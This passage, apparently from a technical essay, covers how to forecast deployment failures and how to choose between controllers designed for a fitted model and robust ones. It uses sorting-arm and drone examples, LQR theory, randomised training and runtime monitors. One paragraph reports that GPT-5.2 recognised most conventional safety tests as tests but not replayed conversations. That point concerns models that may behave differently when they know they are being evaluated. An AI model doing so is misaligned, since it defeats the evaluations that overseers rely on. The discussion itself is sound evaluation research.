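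A deployment simulation can miss rare behaviour if it includes too few conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the team searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, with a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or one conversation in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times, and the team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. For known kinds of misbehaviour, the paper gives a lowest measurable rate of one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

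### Using the logs of a narrow system

The owner of the sorting arm can run the same kind of forecast. Before installing a new policy, the developer runs it on last month's photographs and counts how many parts it would send to the wrong bin, using an inspector's later findings as the correct answers. The developer should also replay the current policy on its own photographs. If the replay gives a failure rate of 1% but the factory's records show 3%, the replay is flawed and its forecast for the new policy deserves little trust. The baseline to beat is the current policy's recorded failure rate.

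Replay works well for choosing a bin, because the choice depends only on the photograph. Grasping is harder to replay because each movement changes the next camera image, so the developer needs a simulator, which has the same problems as the generated robot scenes. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with software agents, whose commands change the files they work on. They had a second language model imitate the computer's responses, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code and records of past responses. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these materials. Guessing would give 50%.

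Replaying last month's photographs shows the effect of a new policy but not of a new building, because the photographs reflect the old lamps and suppliers. This is a bigger problem for a factory, which can change overnight, than for a chatbot, whose users change their habits gradually. Williams and colleagues give the same warning about sudden changes in what a model can do. They also found that older data can still be useful, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when they replayed public chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic. Replay also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional safety tests as tests but only about 5% of replayed conversations, the same share as for real ones. This benefit matters less for the arm, because a sorting policy is unlikely to behave better when it recognises a test.

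Developers can also use logs to estimate how often the conditions that cause a failure occur, which a directed search does not measure. Suppose a search finds that the arm drops 40% of parts when sunlight reflects off a metal tray. The developer can then search the logs for that reflection. If it appears in 50 of 100,000 photographs, it accounts for about 20 dropped parts in every 100,000. If it appears in none, the rule of three puts its share of working time below about 0.003%, and the resulting failures below about 1.2 in 100,000 parts, as long as the bench, trays and windows stay where they are.

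## Choosing between a controller built for the fitted model and one built for model error

Developers can use tests and service logs to roughly estimate how far real conditions will depart from the model behind a controller, which helps them choose between two ways of designing it. Clean-model design, also called certainty-equivalent or nominal design, computes the controller as if the fitted model were exact. Robust design produces a controller that performs acceptably for every model error in a stated range, called an uncertainty set. A clean-model controller tends to perform better when the model is nearly right, but a larger error can make it fail abruptly. In simple systems, engineers can calculate how large an error would cause this failure.

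### Feedback and stability

A feedback controller measures a system again and again, and bases each correction on the latest measurement. Suppose the sorting arm has to carry a tall, narrow part upright on a flat plate. Let x be the part's lean away from vertical and u the correction from the motor. Without any correction, the lean doubles at every step, so the lean at the next step is

x′ = 2x + bu + noise.

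The number b is how strongly the motor affects the lean, and the noise is a small random push from vibration. The developer estimates b from recordings and gets 1.

A simple rule is u = −kx, where k is the gain. The lean then follows x′ = (2 − bk)x + noise. The system is stable if the factor 2 − bk lies between −1 and 1, because the effect of each push then dies away. If the factor's absolute value is greater than 1, the effect grows until the part falls over.

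The linear quadratic problem is to choose the best rule for such a system. In its general form, x and u are lists of numbers, and the system follows x′ = Ax + Bu + noise for some matrices A and B. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R determine how heavily deviations and control effort are penalised. If A and B are known, the best controller has the form u = Kx, and a computer can find K quickly by solving the Riccati equation. Researchers often test ideas on this problem because they can calculate much of it exactly.

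In the arm example, let control effort be free and let the cost be the long-run variance of the lean, in units of the noise variance. The cost of the rule u = −kx is then

1 / (1 − (2 − bk)²).

### Two rules for one motor

With b = 1, the best gain is 2, which makes the factor zero, so the clean-model rule is u = −2x. Its cost is 1.00, and no rule can do better because the latest push always arrives too late to correct.

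Now suppose the second factory uses other motors, and the engineers expect b to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6. A robust rule minimises the highest cost over that range. The highest cost always occurs at one end of the range, so the best gain makes the cost equal at both ends. This requires 2 − 0.6k = 1.6k − 2, which gives k = 1.82.

| True b | Cost of clean-model rule, u = −2x | Cost of robust rule, u = −1.82x |
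|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.78 | 5.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.42 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 1.4 | 2.78 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | Unstable | 2.12 |
| 1.6 | Unstable | 5.76 |

The robust rule's cost is only 3% higher when the model is right, and it still works when b is 1.5 or 1.6, where the clean-model rule drops the part. But the clean-model rule has the lower cost whenever b is below about 1.05. At b = 0.6, its cost is less than half the robust rule's, even though 0.6 is inside the robust rule's uncertainty set. A worst-case design doesn't account for how likely each value of b is, so the robust rule is the wrong choice if the new motors are nearly always weaker than the old one.

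The robust rule also doesn't increase the ratio between the strongest and weakest motors the system can handle. That ratio is always three, because any gain k keeps the system stable for b between 1/k and 3/k. Lowering the gain from 2 to 1.82 moves the stable range from 0.5–1.5 to 0.55–1.65. If the engineers had to cover 0.5 to 1.6, no constant gain would work. If they had expected b to be between 0.6 and 1.4, which is symmetric around the fitted value, the robust calculation would have given a gain of exactly 2. The robust rule helps in this example because the engineers know that b could be further above the fitted value than below it.

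The clean-model rule fails abruptly. Its cost rises from 2.78 at b = 1.4 to 5.26 at 1.45 and about 25 at 1.49, and from 1.5 onwards the lean grows without limit. At b = 1.51, each step multiplies a deviation by −1.02, so the deviation takes about 35 steps to double in size, and a ten-step trial might look normal.

### A delay that neither model contains

Suppose each camera image now reaches the controller one step late. Both rules then respond to the previous lean instead of the current one, and the lean follows

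x(t + 1) = 2x(t) − bk × x(t − 1) + noise.

Such a system is stable only if both solutions of z² − 2z + bk = 0 have magnitude less than 1. The solutions always add to 2, so no constant gain can stabilise the system. With b = 1, deviations grow by about 41% a step under the clean-model rule and 35% under the robust one.

The robust rule could handle any motor strength from 0.6 to 1.6 without the delay, but it can't handle any of them with it. Its guarantee covered only the stated uncertainty set, which included motor strengths but no delays. The list of possible errors therefore matters at least as much as the method that turns the list into a controller.

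If the engineers know about the delay, they can design for it. A rule with memory can predict the current lean from the last measured lean and the last correction, then correct the predicted lean:

u(t) = −2 × (2x(t − 1) + u(t − 1)).

With b = 1, this rule is stable and has a loss of 5.00. But it is stable only for b between 0.75 and 1.25, so the delay makes it more important to estimate the motor's strength accurately.

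### Controllers that learn while they run

An adaptive controller, which keeps adjusting its own settings as new measurements arrive, can also fail when its model leaves out part of the machine's behavior. By around 1980, researchers had proved a wide class of these controllers stable for machines that belonged to an assumed family of models. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) analyzes what happens when the machines also have fast dynamics that the family leaves out, as every physical machine does. The analysis found two places in the adaptation process where a bounded signal could produce unbounded growth. As a result, an input that oscillates at certain frequencies, or a very small disturbance, can push up the controller's gain until it excites the missing dynamics and the system becomes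 unstable.

A gentler version of the arm example shows how a rising gain can cause this. Suppose the lean halves at every step instead of doubling, and b = 1. In a model without a delay, the rule u = −kx is stable for gains up to 1.5. With an unmodelled delay of one step, the limit is 1. If an adaptive controller raised its gain to 1.2, the real system would be unstable even though the controller's model predicted stability.

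When a journal published the work by Rohrs and colleagues on these counterexamples in 1985, the editor noted that it had already spurred years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists the modifications that researchers then developed to counteract the instabilities, and later work on adaptive controllers with guaranteed robustness margins. The counterexamples show that a proof of stability for one family of models is little evidence of stability on a machine outside that family, but they don't show that every adaptive controller is fragile.

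### No guaranteed margin

Controllers built for the fitted model sometimes tolerate some model error. A linear quadratic controller that measures the full state and acts continuously stays stable as long as the motor's effect is more than half its modelled strength. The arm loses stability at b = 1.5 only because it corrects the lean in separate steps.

Most real controllers can't measure everything, though. A camera may show a part's position but not its speed, so a second calculation, the Kalman filter, estimates the speed from past measurements and the model. With this filter added, the task becomes the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that these controllers have no guaranteed margin.

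Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables, one measurement and one control input. The optimal controller works as designed when the model is exact. If the penalty on deviations and the strength of the disturbances are both set to 1, the system becomes unstable when the motor is about 6% stronger than modelled. If both are set to 10,000, an error of about 0.01% is enough. One can make the margin for error as small as one likes by choosing these two numbers. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design separately.

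The example shows that optimality alone gives no protection against model error, so a developer can't cite it as evidence that a controller will tolerate a new motor. The example doesn't show that most such controllers have tiny margins.

### H-infinity design

Robust design calculates a controller that can tolerate model error. Its best-known form, H-infinity design, chooses a controller that keeps the system's H-infinity norm low. For a stable system, this norm is the largest factor by which the system can amplify any input, across all frequencies and, if there are several inputs, all combinations of them.

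The small-gain theorem provides the link to model error. A model error acts like an extra signal fed back into the system. If each trip around the loop multiplies this signal by at most g, and g is below 1, the contributions 1 + g + g² + … add up to at most 1/(1 − g) and the system stays stable. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same factor to limit the performance loss, showing that the square root of the real cost is at most 1/(1 − g) times its value in the model.

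For the clean-model rule in the arm example, g is 2 × |b − 1|, so the theorem guarantees stability for b between 0.5 and 1.5, which here is exactly the true range. Its upper limit on the cost is much less accurate. At b = 1.4, where g is 0.8, the limit is 25 but the real cost is 2.78. The limit is this high because it covers any error of that size, including one that changes from step to step, and a motor that is always 40% too strong is a milder case. The engineers could also have used the test to spot the danger from the delay, because a one-step delay treated as a model error gives g = 4, far above the stability limit of 1. But they would first have had to think of the delay and include it.

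*System Level Synthesis* (Anderson, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulties that followed. When engineers know only the maximum size of the model's error, standard methods solve the design problem exactly. Engineers often know more, for instance that only two of ten parameters are uncertain, and using this knowledge produces much less cautious controllers. But the resulting problems are, in general, too hard to solve exactly, so engineers approximate. It was also unclear how much performance a robust controller would lose as the uncertainty grew.

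### How much each design loses

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, provided an answer for the linear quadratic problem. Their method fits a model, estimates how large its error could be, and designs a controller that is stable for every system within that error. Let ε be the largest error in A or in B, J the controller's cost on the real system, and J* the lowest possible cost. Let K* be the best controller, ‖K*‖ its size, and Ψ the H-infinity norm of the real system under K*, from the noise to the state. The bound for the robust controller is

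J − J* ≤ 10 × (1 + ‖K*‖) × Ψ × J* × ε + terms of order ε²,

as long as ε is at most 1 / (5 × (1 + ‖K*‖) × Ψ). The guaranteed loss is roughly proportional to the model error. This form of the bound comes from Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, who proved a different result for the clean-model controller:

J − J* ≤ 200 × σ² × d × Γ⁹ × τ² / (1 − γ²) × f(ε)².

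Here σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of control inputs, which must not exceed the number of state variables. Γ is one plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem, and τ and γ describe how quickly deviations die away under the best controller. The function f(ε) limits the error in the solution of the Riccati equation. For small errors it is proportional to ε, so the bound on the loss grows with the square of the model error. Halving a small model error therefore quarters the guaranteed loss of the controller built for the fitted model, but only halves that of the robust controller. The result requires positive weights on both deviations and control effort, and a right-hand side smaller than σ².

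That condition is strict. For the arm without the delay, if control effort is now weighted the same as the lean, the best rule becomes u = −1.62x. The robust guarantee applies if both numbers in the model, 2 and 1, are accurate to within about 0.05. The clean-model guarantee requires accuracy to within 0.00004, a tolerance over a thousand times smaller. Direct calculation shows that the clean-model rule is stable for errors of up to about 0.23 in both numbers. Both conditions give error sizes below which a proof works, so they don't predict where failure begins, which may be at a much larger error.

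No single tolerance for model error could apply to every system. Mania and colleagues compare a system in which the control input has a tiny effect with a model in which it has none. The difference between the two can be arbitrarily small, but no controller can stabilise the model, so the clean-model calculation has no solution. Their results also cover controllers with a Kalman filter, but they don't contradict Doyle's, because the permitted error depends on the system and can be as small as Doyle's example requires.

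In a simulation of three linked, slightly unstable units, Dean and colleagues repeated the fitting and design process 100 times. With 60 short recordings per attempt, the controller built for the fitted model stabilised the real system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. When it did, it often performed better than the robust controllers. In the other cases, the user could not have seen the failure from the design calculation alone, although a separate stability test could have revealed it. When the uncertainty is too large, the robust method finds no solution, and the user can see this from its output.

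They also tried a simpler robust method, which required stability for every system in the set but didn't try to minimise the limit on the cost. It performed nearly ten times better than the full method. Mania and colleagues explain that once the model error is small enough, the stability requirement no longer restricts the choice of controller, so the method in effect returns the controller built for the fitted model.

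### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Later work has weakened the contrast between proportional and squared losses. With N recordings, the error in a fitted model usually shrinks as 1/√N, so a loss proportional to the error shrinks at the same rate, and a loss proportional to its square shrinks as 1/N. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved the faster 1/N rate for a robust controller too. That controller minimises the largest gap between its cost and the best possible cost for each system in the set, which differs slightly from minimising the largest cost. Part of the difference between the earlier results therefore came from the proofs rather than the controllers.

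The arm example fits this. If the engineers narrow the range for b from 0.6–1.6 to 0.96–1.06, a tenth of its width, the robust rule's highest loss falls from 4.76 to about 0.01. The drop is more than a hundredfold because the wider range came close to instability.

The bounds on the two controllers' losses still differ in their constants. The clean-model controller achieves the lowest loss that any method can reach as the amount of data grows, while the bound for the robust controller is at least as high and can be much higher when many parameters are unknown. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects a real difference in loss but haven't proved it. The bound for robust design can, however, apply with less data. The data needed for clean-model design grows with the tenth power of a number P that measures how costly the system is to control. For robust design it can grow with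 only the fourth power, although for some systems it grows as fast as for clean-model design. If P is 10, these powers are ten billion and ten thousand. These amounts are sufficient for the proofs, but real controllers may need far less data.

*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) proves a squared-error bound for controllers built for the fitted model, in a setting where the cost function may not penalize some deviations. The bound again holds only when the fitted model is within a stated radius of the true system. The radius is smaller, and the system more delicate, when deviations die away slowly even under the best controller, when the control input has a strong effect, and when a small change in the model changes the controller a lot.

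*Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) studies controllers designed for nonlinear systems using a simplified substitute model. It compares the real system's lowest cost with the substitute's, using the highest cost that any permitted mismatch could produce. An engineer still has to specify which mismatches are permitted.

In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) consider errors in the estimated noise distribution instead of errors in A and B. They design a controller for all noise distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded noise. Its extra loss, compared with a controller that knows the true distribution, grows at most in proportion to that distance when the distance is small, and at most with its square when it is larger. They also bound the number of samples needed to keep this extra loss within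 a given tolerance. For a ten-step task with one disturbance and one measurement error per step, halving the tolerance multiplies that bound by about a million.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) recommends assuming a larger noise covariance than the estimated one and then solving the ordinary problem. In its results, the optimal robust controller greatly reduced the worst-case cost and performed almost as well as the ordinary one when the estimated noise was right. This protects against misjudged noise but may not protect against a misjudged motor. In Doyle's example, designing for stronger disturbances reduces the tolerance for motor error. But Doyle also suggested that adding fictitious noise to the filter's design could improve robustness, so the effect seems to depend on where the designer adds the noise.

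### Matching the design to the expected error

Dean and colleagues estimate the model error with a bootstrap. They simulate new sets of recordings from the fitted model, fit a model to each set, and measure how much the fitted values vary. In their simulation, the estimates were conservative, at about twice the true errors. The developer of the sorting arm could do the same, add known delays to the calculation, and then compare the estimate with the range of b that the clean-model rule tolerates.

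When a system is moving to new conditions, this estimate leaves out the most important part, the shift itself. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from limited data about the old motor, and the theorems about N recordings also assume the motor stays the same. The uncertainty set has to include the expected shift as well as the statistical error. The engineers can get the size of the shift only from outside the old data, for example from the motor's specifications or a few trials at the new site.

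If that combined error is well within the clean-model controller's tolerance, a robust design adds little benefit. If the error exceeds the tolerance, the developer can try a robust design. If the design method finds no solution, the developer can collect data at the new site, change the hardware or narrow the operating domain.

An engineer can also combine the two approaches. *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* (Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis, 2021) expresses both as penalties in one calculation, with an adjustable weight for each. In the paper's simulations, the penalty that promotes robust stability did better with very noisy data, and the penalty that favors the controller built for the fitted model did better otherwise. A combination of the two performed best. The simulations used a linear system that stayed the same, and did not cover real machines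 or shifted data.

Average cost may also be the wrong basis for the decision. If the part must never lean more than 10 degrees because it would hit a guard rail, a low variance isn't enough. Dean, Tu and colleagues designed a robust controller that keeps both the state and the control input within fixed limits for every model error in the set and every disturbance up to a given size. The design needs a rough initial model with a known limit on its error, because no method could guarantee safety without that knowledge. As with the camera delay, the guarantee doesn't cover a disturbance larger than the stated size, such as a worker bumping the bench.

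## How the two designs have performed on real machines and shifted data

The results for linear systems assume that engineers know the form of the equations but not all of the numbers in them. Real machines also have slipping feet, fading batteries and motors that respond late. To handle these problems, some engineers train a controller on many simulated versions of the machine, which is close to robust design. Others measure the machine carefully and train on one accurate simulation, which is close to clean-model design. Some combine the two approaches.

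### Many simulated machines or one measured machine

Training on many simulated versions is called domain randomisation. A program draws new values for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength for each simulated trial, and searches for the controller with the best average result. The controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

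Strict robust design minimises the highest cost instead of the average. For the arm that balances a tall part, if the motor strength b is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6, the gain with the lowest average cost is about 1.79. This is close to the robust rule's 1.82 because a gain that drops the part over even a small range of b has an infinite average cost. In reinforcement learning, a fall usually has a fixed penalty, so a controller can have a good average even if it always falls on a rare variant.

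In careful measurement, called system identification, engineers record the real machine's movements, replay the same commands in a simulator, and adjust the simulator until its movements match. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* describes the usual practice as calibrating the simulator first and then randomising around it. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot's controller trained with randomised friction and mass transferred poorly to the real robot until the engineers added a learned model of the motors.

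Fujinami and colleagues compared domain randomisation with clean-model and robust design on the linear quadratic problem. They drew the simulated variants from a region around the fitted model that shrinks as data accumulate. They proved that, with enough data, the randomised controller approaches optimal performance at the best possible rate, as the clean-model controller does. In 500 repeated simulations, the randomised and robust controllers both stabilised the system with fewer recordings than the clean-model controller needed. As the data grew, the randomised controller caught up with the clean-model one sooner than the robust controller did. The proof doesn't explain randomisation's advantage over clean-model design when data are scarce, because it requires more data for randomisation than for clean-model design.

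One of their examples shows where that advantage can come from. Without control, deviations in a system grow by 5% a step, but the fitted model predicts 1%, and the objective heavily penalizes control effort. The clean-model rule removes about 4.2% of the deviation at each step, so deviations still grow by nearly 1%. A rule designed for 6% growth would remove about 12% and make them shrink. As with robust design, the theory doesn't cover a delay that is missing from every simulated variant.

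### Drone racing

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a network trained by reinforcement learning with two forms of optimal control, which calculates commands from an explicit model during flight. One form, trajectory tracking, follows a precomputed plan that fixes where the drone should be at each moment. The other, contouring control, follows a path but sets its own timing. All three methods used the same simple drone model. On the real drone, the success rates were 0% for trajectory tracking, 50% for contouring control and 85% for the network.

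Song and colleagues credit this result mainly to the objective, although it looks like a success for robust design because the network could train with randomised thrust and drag. Optimal control minimised the distance from a plan, while the network was rewarded for progress towards the next gate. When they trained a network to follow the plan instead, it tracked the plan less accurately than optimal control did, and both failed in a more realistic simulator. A network rewarded for gate progress passed every gate in that simulator, even without randomised training. A plan that already uses full thrust leaves no spare power for corrections, whereas the gate-progress network can take another path.

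The clean-model design has also done better than a 0% success rate. In earlier work, engineers tracked the fastest trajectory with the maximum thrust reduced, and the real drone succeeded every time. Leaving some thrust unused made the drone reliable, but its laps took 6.12 seconds, about 14% longer than the network's 5.35 seconds.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) argues that many comparisons unfairly favour reinforcement learning. Researchers often tune the classical controller by hand for hovering and give it no preview of the path, while they train the network on the actual task. In simulation, Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, practice trajectories and preview. On a drone with a fixed arm, the classical controller's average reward was 13.8 out of 15 and the network's was 13.6. On a plain drone, the network averaged 14.2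 and the classical controller 13.4. The network also kept a clear advantage in fast manoeuvres, catching a thrown ball within 0.79 seconds in 65% of attempts, compared with 30% for the classical controller.

They also tested what happens when training leaves out the motors' lag and limits. A network trained this way earned a reward of 2.9 in the more realistic simulation, compared with 13.1 for one trained with these effects. The classical controller scored about 12.6 whether or not its tuning included them. Errors of up to 20% in the simulator's values for mass, inertia and thrust did much less harm to the network than leaving out the motor effects. A network trained without randomisation scored 13.3 under those errors, only 0.2 below the best randomised one.

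*One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of randomisation on real drones. The researchers estimated the properties of two racing drones from manual flights, then trained networks with those properties fixed or varied by up to 10%, 20% or 30%. They trained another network on property ranges wide enough to include both drones. The table gives the average reward over three real flights and over simulations of the same flights.

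| Variation in training | Small drone, simulated | Small drone, real | Large drone, simulated | Large drone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| Wide enough for both drones | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The networks that did best in simulation failed on the real drones. A variation of 10% was enough to prevent this failure, and more than that mostly made the drones slower. The best amount could be below 10%, since Ferede and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 10%. Among the networks trained for one drone, the simulated reward also predicted the real reward more accurately as the variation increased. It was about 30% too high with 10% variation and 13% to 18% too high with 30% variation.

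Randomising around one machine gave almost no protection on a different one. In simulation, networks trained with 30% variation for only the small drone or only the large one crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the other. The network trained for both crashed in 5.4% of runs on the small drone and 1.2% on the large one.

### Heavy loads and slippery floors

Measuring a robot's properties has worked better than heavy randomisation when the robot must move precisely. In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-legged robot with a 4.7 kg load, about a third of its weight. Their baseline accounted for the load and used modest randomisation in training. Compared with this baseline, heavy randomisation increased the error in the length of a forward jump by 75%, while measuring the loaded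 robot's properties reduced it by 52%. For a turning jump, heavy randomisation increased the error by 40% and measurement reduced it by 63%. Heavy randomisation helped only when the robot had to tilt its body on command, and measurement helped more in that task too.

Only the measured design used recordings of the loaded robot, so the two did not have equal information. The measured design also kept the baseline's modest randomisation. The errors measure precision rather than falls, and the experiment doesn't show which controller would cope better if someone changed the load without warning.

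The widest success for measurement comes from Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*. They suspended robots with their legs in the air, moved all the joints for 20 to 60 seconds, and fitted the inertia, damping, friction and position error of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. They then trained walking controllers without randomising these values. The approach worked on three main robots and ten more, and cut the energy one robot needed to travel a given distance by 32% compared with earlier methods. The training still randomised conditions outside the robot, including the terrain, the ground friction and pushes. None of the three controllers in the main comparison trained with randomised joint values, so the comparison doesn't show that randomising them would have done worse.

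*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19 kg two-legged robot with a 15 kg load and, separately, on a slippery floor. These are the success rates in simulation.

| Design | Recordings from the new condition? | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | No | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | No | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation, adapting while walking | No | 70% | 95% |
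| Measured load and friction | Yes | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model of the robot in the new condition | Yes | 97% | 99% |

The 0% for wide randomisation is partly due to how the trials were scored. The robot stayed stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as a failure because the task was to walk upright. The 0% for measurement on the slippery floor is a real failure. The fitting procedure estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when it was 0.25, so the controller trained for a floor with far more grip than the real one had.

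The learned model needed about 30 minutes of recordings in each condition. On the real robot, the resulting controller succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface, while narrow randomisation failed every time. Dai and colleagues did not run the other designs on the real robot, so they compared wide randomisation with measurement only in simulation.

Updating the model also helps model-based controllers. Model predictive control recalculates its plan from a model at every step. In *A Nonlinear MPC Framework for Loco-Manipulation of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025), this method kept a real four-legged robot stable with an unknown 1 kg load in its arm. In *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), robots carried an unknown load over randomly generated rough terrain. A controller that kept estimating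 the load succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 19% for one with a fixed model.

### Wind, faults and robot arms

The better controller in wind depends on what the task penalises. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) reports that, in real flights, a learned controller wobbled less and recovered faster from knocks than predictive control, but hovered further from its target. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a single network that controlled a drone in winds of about 7 metres per second. The network also flew a drone with four different propellers, although it had never trained on one whose rotors responded differently from each other. This second result shows that learned controllers don't always fail when something is missing from their training.

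*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested both controllers on a simulated drone whose thrusters had changed in strength, three of them becoming weaker. The learned controller had not trained on this fault, and predictive control was given no information about it. The learned controller still recovered from considerable pushes, while predictive control failed almost every time. According to the paper, predictive control would probably do much better with an estimate of the fault, so the test only compares the controllers without fault detection.

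For robot arms, *Fail2Progress* (2025) compared training data from randomly varied scenes with data aimed at failures the robot had already had. Average success was 48% with random variation and 86% with targeted data, over 300 trials each. The targeted method had more information, which came from letting the robot fail first. This result supports using the failure searches and service logs described earlier to choose what to vary.

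### Training predictors for the worst mix

Ordinary training of a predictor, the counterpart of clean-model design, minimises its average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the highest average loss over a set of possible distributions:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ)],

where θ stands for the predictor's weights and U is the uncertainty set. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), U contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. A related method sets a target loss and lets the loss exceed it only in proportion to the size of the shift.

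Group DRO is a simpler version that minimises the loss on the worst-performing known group. Suppose 5% of the arm's parts are oily. Predictor A misjudges 1% of dry parts and 30% of oily ones, and predictor B misjudges 4% and 6%. A's overall error is 2.5% and B's is 4.1%, so ordinary training would favour A, while group DRO would favour B. B makes more mistakes overall than A unless more than about 11% of the parts are oily.

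Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. The networks also needed strong regularisation, a penalty or early stop that keeps them from fitting the training data perfectly. Without it, the training loss is near zero in every group, so the method has no worst group to improve.

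The method used the group of each training example, which ordinary training did not. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that ordinary training did about as well with equal numbers of examples from each group. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing the groups rather than from the worst-case calculation.

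The gains have mostly disappeared when the new setting is unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets that tests predictors on a kind of image missing from training, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. After tuning every method the same way, they found that none of the specialised methods, including group DRO, beat ordinary training by more than about one point on average.

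WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets with real shifts, gave a similar result. On tumour images from a new hospital, group DRO scored 68% and ordinary training 70%. The main exception was toxic comment detection, where the groups at risk were comments that mention particular identities. Those groups were labelled in the training data, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst one from 56% to 70%.

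Results on tabular data also give little support to robust training without knowledge of the shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of uncertainty set. An uncertainty set built by reweighting old examples also can't include a new relationship between inputs and answers, which was the most common kind of shift in their data.

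Large pretrained models have not removed the accuracy gap between groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) trained predictors on data from one US state and tested them on another. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 78.2% accuracy overall and 64.3% on the worst group. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, averaged 78.3% and 64.5%. XGBoost's worst-group accuracy was only 1.7 points higher when it was trained and tested in the same state, so a forecaster who tracked only the effect of moving between states would miss most of the weakness.

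### Conditions that favour each design

The developer of the sorting arm should measure a property if it will stay the same in use and can be estimated from the available movements. The strength and delay of an installed motor usually qualify. Friction may not, because an arm that never lets a part slip produces little data about how easily parts slip. The developer can check the fit by predicting recordings left out of the fitting, preferably of faster or rougher movements.

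Randomisation suits properties that change too quickly or unpredictably to measure, such as the weight of the next part. It is more useful when a failure would be much worse than a slower movement. The range should cover the values expected in use and little else, since a wider range can produce overly cautious movement, such as walking on the knees. If a new condition will last for months and half an hour of recording is safe, updating the model will probably work better than either a fixed measurement or a wider range.

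Group DRO or balanced data is a reasonable choice for the network that chooses bins if the developer can label the parts at risk, and either expects them to be more common in use than in training or considers mistakes on them especially serious. Without those labels, the evidence favours ordinary training, with the effort going into tuning and gathering examples from the new factory.

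## Detecting harmful change while the system runs

Every design so far depends on a forecast of how much conditions will change, and the forecast may be wrong. Developers therefore run a monitor alongside the system to raise an alarm when something seems to have changed. A monitor may check whether an input is unusual, whether a particular output is wrong, or whether average performance has fallen. These checks can give different results, as these events at the sorting arm's bench show.

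| Event | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Lower average performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part arrives on a green tray, and the policy ignores trays | Yes | No | No |
| The policy misjudges one faint scratch of a common kind | No | Yes | No |
| The customer stops accepting scratched parts | No | Yes, for scratched parts | Yes |
| A lamp fails, and the policy misjudges most parts | Yes | Usually | Yes |

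An anomaly detector would raise a needless alarm about the green tray and miss the scratch and the new rule.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors for image classifiers confuse these questions. A network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. A familiar kind of photograph that shows several objects can also leave a network unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here an image of a new class, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

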